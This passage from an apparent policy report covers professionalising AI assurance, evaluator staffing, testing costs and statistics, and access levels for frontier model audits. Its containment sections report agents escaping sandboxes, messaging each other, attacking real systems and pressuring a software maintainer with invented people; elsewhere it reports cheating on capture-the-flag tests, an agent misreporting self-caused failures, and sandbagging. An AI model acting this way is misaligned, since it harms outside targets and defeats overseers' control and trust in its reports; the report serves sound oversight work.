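Britain has the most detailed public plan for turning this improvised training into a profession. Its September 2025 roadmap came out of economic growth policy and covers the whole AI assurance market, of which frontier testing is a small part. The UK government estimates that the market already employs 12,500 people and could grow from £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if barriers to AI adoption fall. A director of the trade association techUK spoke of slower growth, six-fold over a decade, at the launch of the consortium carrying out the plan, according to BCS, the professional body for computing.

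The size of the market also depends on which firms are counted. The government gives a total of more than 524 companies, and in November 2024 it estimated that 161 assurance firms were based in the UK. Groves and colleagues cite a figure of around 80 firms that specialise in AI assurance. The roadmap describes firms that do only third-party work as a fairly small part of the market.

The UK government identifies four barriers to growth:

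- Quality is unclear. Customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad, and the technical standards are still in development. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- Skills are short, especially at smaller firms, which find it hard to attract and keep suitable people.
- Assurance firms struggle to get information from clients, some of whom don't keep proper records of their own systems.
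- Innovation is weak because investors have little incentive to pay for new testing methods and there are few places where developers and assurers can work on them together.

To deal with the first barrier, the government considered three ways of showing customers that an assurance provider is competent. For a firm that tests hiring software for bias, for example, the government could arrange for staff to earn a personal qualification, for the bias test to carry a quality mark, or for an official body to assess the whole firm.

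Certifying the test would make results more consistent across firms, and might help British firms sell abroad, because certification would be based on international standards. But assurance firms usually combine several methods to suit each client, so certifying one method would cover only part of their work. Certification is also slow and expensive, might imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and gives firms a reason not to change a method once it is certified.

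Accreditation means assessing the whole firm, which in Britain is the job of the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation would give buyers an obvious mark to look for. But assessors need a standard to apply, and assurance firms do such different things that a general standard would be hard to write. The few existing standards cover only parts of the work.

The government chose to start with individuals, largely because the alternatives were weaker. A person can show knowledge and good conduct before the field has agreed on methods. There was also demand, since BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people in cybersecurity, was a model to copy. The government still thought it premature to set up a regulated professional body, so it decided to begin with a code of ethics and a list of required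 skills, and then work towards certification or registration. Certification usually means that someone has completed training and passed an exam, while registration means that an industry authority has checked the skills and experience they already have.

AI auditing will probably be the first specialism, because it is more mature than the rest of the market and because independent checking matters most there. Starting with auditing makes sense for checking hiring software or credit scoring. It is less obviously right for frontier testing, which is short of people who can draw out a new model's full capabilities. A code of ethics won't increase their number.

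### The consortium's first months

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is in charge of this programme, started in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. The BCS launch announcement names Emma McGuigan as chair. The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. techUK leads an advisory group for industry.

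BCS lists five strands of work for the first year. One group will write the skills and competencies framework, drawing on neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit. Another will write the voluntary code of ethics and design a process for registering people who follow it. A third will set out what information each type of assurance needs, and a fourth will recommend data standards and ways to make British qualifications work abroad. The last will consider longer-term questions, including whether to certify people or register them, and whether staff who check their own employer's systems belong in the same profession as outside evaluators.

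Progress was modest by autumn. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September conference marking the roadmap's anniversary, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. The sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body to uphold standards. Four months is a short time to build a profession, and the consortium has until mid-2027. But frontier developers will probably have released several generations of models between the roadmap's publication and the completion of the first framework.

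It also matters who is writing the framework. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify assurance professionals, many interviewees suggested their own organisations. Several consortium members sell or grant some form of recognition, so they have relevant experience but would also benefit if the profession needed a lot of it. None of the founding members mainly tests frontier models. According to techUK, the AI Security Institute works with the National Physical Laboratory on a separate strand about measurement, so the Institute's knowledge may reach the framework indirectly. If it doesn't, the framework could describe technical testers poorly even if it describes governance auditors well.

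### What existing credentials attest

Various certificates already exist, some for people and others for organisations, and buyers can easily confuse them. The certificates are based on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 | A testing laboratory | The laboratory can carry out named tests competently and impartially | Whether those tests measure the danger that matters |
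| Accreditation to ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | The body is fit to audit and certify companies' systems for managing AI | Whether it could test a model |
| Certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 | A company that makes or uses AI | The company has a management system that meets the standard | How well the system works, and whether the company's AI is safe |
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | An individual | The holder has passed an exam on AI law, risk and governance | Whether the holder can run a technical test |
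| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | An individual who is already a qualified auditor | The holder has passed an exam on auditing AI | Whether the holder can get a frontier model to show its full ability |

For organisational certificates, a national accreditation body such as UKAS approves a certification body, which then approves a company's management system. Everyone involved can do their job properly without anyone testing the company's model. Groves and colleagues found many practitioners sceptical of ISO/IEC 42001 because it often requires a process to exist but not to be any good. One auditor said that a company could comply by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount.

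ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to what a frontier institute does, because it concerns testing. It suits work that repeats a known procedure, such as measuring lead in drinking water. An institute could probably meet it for a fixed set of cyber tasks that it runs on every model. Meeting the standard would be harder for exploratory work, where the tester changes the method halfway through because the model did something unexpected.

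Two smaller organisations, BABL AI and ForHumanity, train and certify AI auditors through their own programmes. The UK government found it difficult to judge the quality of the certifications on offer, and none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. Buyers have the same difficulty. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certifications "just look nice" and others imply real ability, but that it is hard to know which is which.

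### Recruiting and keeping evaluators

Training evaluators has limited value to a country if they then go to work for developers, as many of them could. Developers want engineers who can get the most out of a frontier model, and a company with billions in revenue can outbid a ministry or a charity. Public bodies also usually have fixed pay scales, so an institute that wants to hire a top engineer may need permission to pay more than its director earns.

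Demand from the rest of the economy makes this worse. The UK government expects to have to train tens of thousands of AI professionals within five years, and most of them will go into building and using AI. Assurance firms and banks want the same data scientists and security specialists.

Staff at a public institute can test models from several companies, work with secret intelligence about attackers, and advise ministers directly, none of which a developer can offer. Some people will accept a lower salary for that, at least for a few years, but the institute should plan for them to leave. If six specialists stay for two years each, one leaves every four months on average. If each is the only person who understands a step of the novice experiment, any departure could leave the institute unable to run it. The institute can guard against this by writing down its methods and having a second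 person with every important skill.

Security clearance requirements narrow the choice of candidates further. Vetting can take months and often depends on citizenship or years of residence, which is a problem in a field that recruits internationally. The institute can reduce this problem by dividing the work so that fewer people need access to secret material. The biologists who write the threat model may need it, but the engineer who builds the software around the AI probably doesn't. If every post requires the highest clearance, the institute will lose good applicants without improving security.

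Secondments, in which an employer lends somebody for a fixed period, are most useful for subject expertise. An institute might need a virologist full-time for three months and then hardly at all until the next model. A virologist who goes back to a university laboratory also keeps up with the science, which a permanent civil servant might not. Secondments from developers bring in knowledge that outsiders lack, but they create a conflict of interest because the person will return to a company whose products the institute tests. That person should not work on evaluations of the company's models.

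Fellowships do more for people at the start of their careers. A fellow who spends a year on live evaluations gets the in-house training that the Turing researchers found employers relying on, without having to find a firm willing to pay for it. But teaching fellows takes time from experienced staff, who are the scarcest people in the organisation.

### Whether credentials fix bad practice in place

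New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of making a profession official too early. The law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure auditors must use, the impact ratio. This is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 27 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. That looks reasonably fair, but a tool that chose people at random could get the same result. Practitioners therefore complained to Groves and colleagues that the law doesn't take accuracy into account. Auditors whose qualification is based on the impact ratio will keep calculating it, and clients who have paid for it won't ask for more.

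Some of those practitioners defended the law as a start, because it got companies used to outside audits. Others feared that even a short period of inadequate standards would turn assurance into a formality and damage the profession's reputation. The experience with ISO/IEC 42001 gives some support to the second view, though nobody has measured whether audits under weak standards get better or worse over time.

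A poor credential could also mislead people. Experienced evaluators have little reason to sit an exam, so the certificate might end up marking out beginners. Many people already overestimate how much AI tools are checked. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

Groves and colleagues propose certifying evaluators in modules, so that someone could qualify in, say, risk management or the testing of language models, and add or renew modules as the technology changes. Two of their interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against professionals who break the rules. Modules would help, but each would still need an exam, and an exam on frontier AI would be out of date within months. A practical test would last longer. An examiner could give candidates a model with a weakness the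 examiner knows about and see whether they find it. This would test the skill directly and let candidates use current methods.

The objection therefore applies much more strongly to credentials for technical testers than to credentials for auditors, because rules about conflicts of interest, record-keeping and honest reporting don't change with every new model. A profession can safely set those rules early.

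### Whether AI agents could do the work

If AI agents could run evaluations, a country could avoid much of the work of training evaluators. Agents already write code and analyse data well, and models now do some of the grading in automated tests. Epoch AI has tested how much more they can do by giving models tasks from its own work. That work includes planning experiments, running them and writing up the results, so it resembles an evaluator's job more closely than most benchmarks do.

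Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for a human employee. At 100%, Epoch could have handed the task over. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

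While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A skilled elicitation engineer's job is to prevent this mistake, which would make a risky model look safe in a dangerous-capability test.

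In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again found that none met the employee standard. Those two lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score is not enough to show that an agent can do an evaluator's job.

These studies are small. The October one used 11 tasks, and Epoch's staff both set the standard and graded work that might one day replace their own. They do seem willing to give up tasks, though. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the study after Fable 5.1 became good enough at it, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

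AI agents will probably take over evaluators' work one task at a time, starting with the tasks that are easiest to check. A team of five may soon do the work of ten. People would still write the threat model, notice when a result makes no sense and decide what to tell a minister. Those tasks need experience, which people have usually gained by doing the routine work that agents would take over first. An institute that stops hiring junior staff may therefore have too few experienced evaluators later.

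Even a much better agent would leave a problem of trust, because the most capable agents come from the companies whose models need testing. An institute that used a developer's agent to evaluate that developer's next model would be relying on the company again, and might also be sending it the test questions. The institute could use a rival's agent or run an open-weight model on its own machines, but these would be somewhat less capable, and it would still need someone who could tell when the agent was wrong.

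## The facilities needed to test advanced AI

To find out whether a new model can break into a company's network, an institute needs computing power, software that sets the task and records what the model does, an imitation network to attack, and questions that the developer has never seen. Biological tests also need laboratories and volunteers, and tests based on secret intelligence need guarded rooms. A country can rent or download much of this. Running enough attempts to trust the result is harder, and so is keeping a capable model away from real targets, which several of the best-funded organisations in the field failed to do in 2026.

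### How many attempts a test needs

A model's answers vary between attempts, so evaluators run many attempts and report the share that succeed. With a true success rate of p and n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that.

For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 attempts (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²). Halving the margin would take four times as many.

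The formula doesn't work when every attempt fails, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an institute that sees 300 straight failures can't rule out a success rate of about 1%.

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and they seldom are. Good tasks take a long time to write, so evaluators usually write a few dozen and repeat each one. With 40 tasks and 10 attempts at each, an institute has 400 attempts. But if the model always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other 36, the repeats add no information. The institute then has only 40 independent observations, and its margin of error is about 9 percentage points instead of 3.

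Most tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians allow for repeats by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the results on one task are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 attempts give about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin is about 7 points.

Repeating a task is still useful for finding out whether a model can ever do it. A claim about hacking in general requires testing on more tasks, and even then it has limits. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that the model has the ability, and evaluators can predict its results on other tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how well those results carry over to a different setting. For example, a model's failure to break into an imitation bank network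 is weak evidence that it would fail against a hospital's network.

### What the attempts cost

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. The bill for a test is roughly:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A test with 40 tasks, 10 attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt would cost $4,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, which many testing firms could afford. (Prices differ between models, and developers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.) But an agent attacking a network may work for hours or days, and *Optimal stopping* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. If each attempt used 100 million, the same test would cost $200,000.

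Spreading the attempts over 384 different tasks would use about as many tokens and give a much better estimate. But writing the additional 344 tasks would take about seven years of a specialist's time, at a week per task. AISI spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests.

Capping the tokens in each attempt saves money but can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI found that tests with fixed token budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. An institute that can't afford higher caps would therefore make its largest errors on newer models, which are the most important to assess.

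Evaluators do better to stop testing once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a free tool from the institute that keeps sampling the questions whose results are still uncertain and drops the rest. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 questions and 10 attempts at each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions. The saving depends on the test's design. Tests of dangerous abilities may save less, because the tool samples more cautiously as the success rate approaches zero, where rare successes matter most.

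Evaluators can also start with quick tests. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was piloting a system in which automated tests took a few days, a worrying result led to one or two weeks of manual testing, and a very worrying one led to several weeks of work with outside experts or human volunteers. If the quick tests miss a problem, evaluators may never run the longer tests that could have found it. The institute called it an open question how well results at one level predict results at the next.

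### Evaluation software

Evaluation software gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools, records each step and marks the result. The UK institute released its own, Inspect, for free in 2024. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Marking is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

Shared testing software makes a country's results easier to compare with others' than software it writes itself. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because one gave it more time or wrote a better prompt. An international network of government institutes therefore wrote its first guide to good practice, which it finished in July 2026. The guide covers settings, scoring, elicitation and record-keeping, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions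 in AI measurement* (2026).

A serious weakness of automatic marking is that a model can find the flag by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting those successes would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, but discarding them could hide a different and possibly more worrying ability, so someone has to read what the model did. The institute has published tools that help evaluators search long transcripts and check their interpretation, which matters when one attempt can produce more text than a person could read in a month.

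### Keeping test questions private

If a model has already seen the answers to a test, the test no longer measures the model's ability. Published questions get copied around the web and may end up in training data even if no developer trains for the test on purpose.

AI agents can also look up a test while taking it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that gained internet access without permission during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Some found the test's public paper and code, and most obtained the correct flag by cheating.

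Evaluators keep some questions unpublished and also need separate tasks for practice. When the AI Security Institute looks for the prompts and tools that get the most out of a model, it doesn't use the tasks on which it will score the model. Otherwise it would be fitting its methods to the test and could overestimate the model's ability.

Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking them. According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute recommends fully explaining an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding sensitive biological, chemical and cyber datasets. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers still have to trust that the questions are good, and Epoch AI's reviews of benchmarks suggest that many aren't. A second institute could check them confidentially.

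Test questions are hard to keep private once testing begins. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers. A secure enclave, which can run a test without showing the questions to the developer, might solve this. Until secure enclaves are common, an institute should assume that questions become less useful each time they are used, and keep some in reserve.

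### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a public facility that tests AI models on unpublished data. In its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) presents itself as a neutral host for two kinds of participant. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can see, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. For example, a genetics laboratory could find out which model reads its images best without having to build a test.

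The first three tasks involve analysing images or video for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST will publish a leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. It protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, an American category for material that is sensitive but not secret, according to its *FAQs*.

The facility opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans four phases of growth and eventually hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates and says the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many people take part. It also warns that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

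This is a good design for comparing models fairly, and other countries could copy it. But none of the first tasks tests a dangerous ability, and participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can decline to take part. A version for testing hacking or biological weapons abilities would need tighter security and a way to obtain the models.

### Laboratories, volunteers and secure rooms

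To run the novice experiment on biological attacks, an institute needs a laboratory, safety staff and harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute notes that experts must check whether these substitutes are realistic. Whoever runs the experiment must also decide how much time volunteers get, whether they may use the internet, how to reward good work and how to check that they are paying attention. These details can change the result. For example, if the volunteers without the model get bored and give up, the model will look more helpful than it is.

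Such studies are expensive even before laboratory costs. Paying 200 volunteers $20 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $160,000. Most countries don't need a permanent laboratory, because a university could host the study. Keeping a list of volunteers who have already passed the necessary checks may be worthwhile, since recruiting them from scratch could take longer than the developer is willing to wait.

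Staff who use secret information about attackers need a guarded room and approved computers. But a closed model usually runs on its developer's commercial servers, and staff can't send classified questions there. The developer could install a copy of the model on approved government machines, but it would then have to trust the government with its most valuable asset. Alternatively, staff could write an unclassified question that requires the same skill, though the test would be less realistic.

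### Sandboxes and cyber ranges

A cyber range is an imitation network with its own machines, accounts and weaknesses. It lets evaluators test whether a model can put together a long attack, which they can't do with a single puzzle. The range runs inside a sandbox meant to isolate it.

A sandbox should also reveal as little as possible about who is running the test, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Hiding this information is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

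### How containment failed in 2026

At OpenAI, agents in supposedly isolated tests found a way out through an internal service connected to the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for each other. They eventually broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. One team saw some of this activity later that month, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the rest.

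The test's design made matters worse because agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for other ways. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident, 93% came from those 198.

Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they did not have to escape. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

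That is reassuring about Anthropic, but other developers may not have looked as hard. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), many researchers at frontier companies think that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

The UK institute had similar trouble after deliberately leaving an internet connection on to give the models what a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of which were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public software and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who rejected the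 code. The institute found no resulting harm.

The agents had been misbehaving for about three days when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, but nobody had been watching the tests as they ran. A mistake in some of the instructions had made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits. That can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some attempts where the agents had everything they needed.

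Clearer signs that the targets were real might not have been enough either. Mythos 5 also caused one of the four incidents Anthropic reported. When Anthropic replayed parts of that incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Poor containment also spoils the measurements. In the British test, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, while at OpenAI agents shared their discoveries. Because the attempts were no longer independent, the usual margin of error would be too small. A successful agent may also have had help from another attempt, and if so, its score doesn't show what it could do alone.

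### Containing a model without spoiling the test

Anthropic had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it describes asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter rules:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
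- Let the model look for flaws in the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Make sure that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, in the form of instructions.
- Monitor each attempt as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The UK institute made similar changes. Its staff now have to justify internet access each time, and it has added live monitoring.

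Governments have also started to publish advice. In October, American agencies including the National Security Agency recommended technical controls, outside auditors and rules for shutting tests down. The advice is voluntary, but CyberScoop calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and practising an emergency shutdown.

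It is difficult to decide how much of the monitoring AI systems should do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely on them almost entirely because there is too much data for people to read. The American agencies advise against relying on them alone, and some of Anthropic's results support this advice. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation. Its newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Even so, a blocked network connection has an advantage over an AI monitor, because a model's arguments cannot affect it.

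Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers download tools and look things up. An institute can copy the likely tools and documents into the sandbox beforehand, but it has to guess what a capable model would use. If it guesses badly, it may underestimate the danger. This limitation seems acceptable because internet access could let a model with its safeguards off attack strangers, but the report of results should mention it.

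Failures also delay testing. The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in response to the incident, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that most evaluation could resume. Developers can release a new model during a pause of that length.

### Public investment

Britain has invested most visibly in computing. When the government set up its institute, AISI, in 2023, it promised AISI priority access to a £300 million network of supercomputers. AISI describes its computing resources as "substantial" without giving a figure. Supercomputers are useful for studying open-weight models, retraining them and running large simulations. They are less useful for testing a closed model, because it runs on its developer's servers and AISI depends on its own budget for tokens and the limits the developer sets.

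The British roadmap of September 2025 included an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for the wider assurance market, to support new ways of testing AI. Applications were due to open in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether the first round opened on time. The fund could pay for a good number of research projects but not a frontier testing centre, given the estimate of at least $155 million to set up an enlarged American one.

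The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are larger but have a different purpose. The European Commission and member states committed more than €220 million over five years, starting in 2023, to four networks covering farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. A company can test a weeding robot in a real field or a diagnostic tool in a hospital setting. This kind of investment supports the many uses of AI that don't involve a frontier model, but it does little to help a country test whether a model can attack a power company.

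### Shared facilities

Sharing a testing facility is attractive because good containment is expensive and needs unusual expertise. Small evaluators working alone would probably build mediocre sandboxes, but ten of them together might pay for a good one and for staff to monitor it day and night. Sharing data also makes results comparable, as it does at NIST.

But a shared facility can spread one mistake to every institute that uses it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one partner, and a single kind of error led to attacks by four different models. If several national institutes had used the same environment, they might all have had the same problem. A leak of the shared questions would spoil every institute's tests, and a pause like the British one would stop all their work.

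Users may also have to wait. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, which is fair, but an institute with two weeks before a launch can't wait in a long queue. The facility's owner can also decide what other people test there. This would limit those users' independence, as a lack of their own computing power did for some African evaluators.

Evaluators should probably share the expensive and standard parts, such as computers, laboratories and basic sandbox software, while each keeps its own questions and the right to run its own tests. For the most important claims, a second evaluator should use a separately built environment, since otherwise it may repeat the first one's errors.

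### How quickly facilities go out of date

Tests can become too easy within months, while computers and laboratories last for years. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. If the length doubles every four months, an institute that needs an eight-hour task to challenge the best models in January will need a 64-hour task a year later. By spring 2026, two models had completed all of one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Once most new models can do that, evaluators can no longer use the simulation to tell which of them is more dangerous.

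Safety arrangements go out of date too, and this may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. AISI had judged the risk of giving earlier generations of models internet access acceptable, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

A one-off grant is therefore a poor way to pay for a facility. In the proposal to enlarge the American institute, yearly running costs were roughly half the setup cost, and a country that budgets only for the building and the computers will soon have nothing useful to run on those computers. It will also need to recheck its sandbox for each new generation of models. Anthropic's rule that the model itself should look for flaws before a test makes this check routine, although a deceptive model might not report everything it found.

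## How much information an evaluator needs

How much information an evaluator needs depends mainly on the question they are trying to answer. A developer that lets outsiders test a model can give them the chat window its customers use, or the model's weights and the records of how staff trained it.

### Four kinds of access

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI and added "outside-the-box" for information about a model beyond the model itself.

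| Access | What the developer hands over | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to the system and read its outputs | Does the model answer this harmful request? | When the model refuses, could it have answered? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word or the activity of some artificial neurons | How likely was a harmful answer that didn't appear in the test? | Would further training bring out an ability that the model doesn't show? |
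| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity, with the ability to train it further | Does a refusal hide an ability? | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and details of how the company uses the model | Did the developer train on the test? Does the company follow its own policy? | How will the model respond to a new request? |

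Grey-box access can greatly reduce the sampling an evaluator needs. Suppose a harmful answer consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The model will produce that answer about once in 10,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001), and an evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate this without running the attempts. The method is less useful for long tasks such as hacking a network, because a model can succeed in too many different ways to list.

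With white-box access, an evaluator can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The evaluator can use them to search methodically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. This search often finds strings of gibberish that a human tester wouldn't think to try.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box testers can try many conversations and report that they saw no flattery. If white-box testers find that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, they have stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

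To check whether a company follows its own policy, an auditor needs decision records and interviews with staff; even full access to the model is not enough. The policy must also be specific enough for the auditor to identify a violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against practices from other high-risk industries and found a median score of 18%. Many policies say that the company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", so an auditor with every document might still be unable to tell whether the company had complied. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

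Evaluators don't use the four terms consistently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mostly classes it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs and instructions of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. An evaluation report should list what the developer provided, because readers learn very little from "grey-box" alone.

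### What a negative result means

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model can help with a dangerous task. They test the public product, and it doesn't help. If the safeguards would have stopped a capable model 95% of the time, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to 29% (0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70)). Now suppose they instead test a version without safeguards, using methods that would miss a real ability 20% of the time. A negative result then reduces the chance to about 8% (0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70)). The numbers are made up and the calculation leaves out false alarms, but the example shows why evaluators ask for versions without safeguards.

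Evaluators most often want the "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If this version fails at a task, refusal isn't the cause, although weak elicitation still could be.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read this "chain of thought" can often tell whether a model couldn't do a task or was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Reasoning that reveals sandbagging is strong evidence of it, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model tried its best, because what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions experiments on how misleading AI reasoning can be, and information from companies that have observed misleading reasoning.

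Fine-tuning lets evaluators check for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model still can't do a task after serious fine-tuning, it probably has no hidden ability to do so. Success is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new. Evaluators can check this by giving an older, weaker model the same training. Fine-tuning matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves or that a thief might steal.

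The time evaluators have also affects what a negative result means. Evaluators with a week have to use the tests they already have, and can't do much about one that breaks. They can report that they found no obvious danger, which is a weaker claim than that they looked hard and found none. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one tested.

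A model's training data can also affect how evaluators interpret its good behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests or memorised similar ones. Evaluators who can search the training data can at least check whether it contains similar tests.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make this clear. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an audit at a high level can still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

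| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, including its reasoning, and the company's written statements | Most of what the company says about itself | Already piloted |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
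| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident records, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

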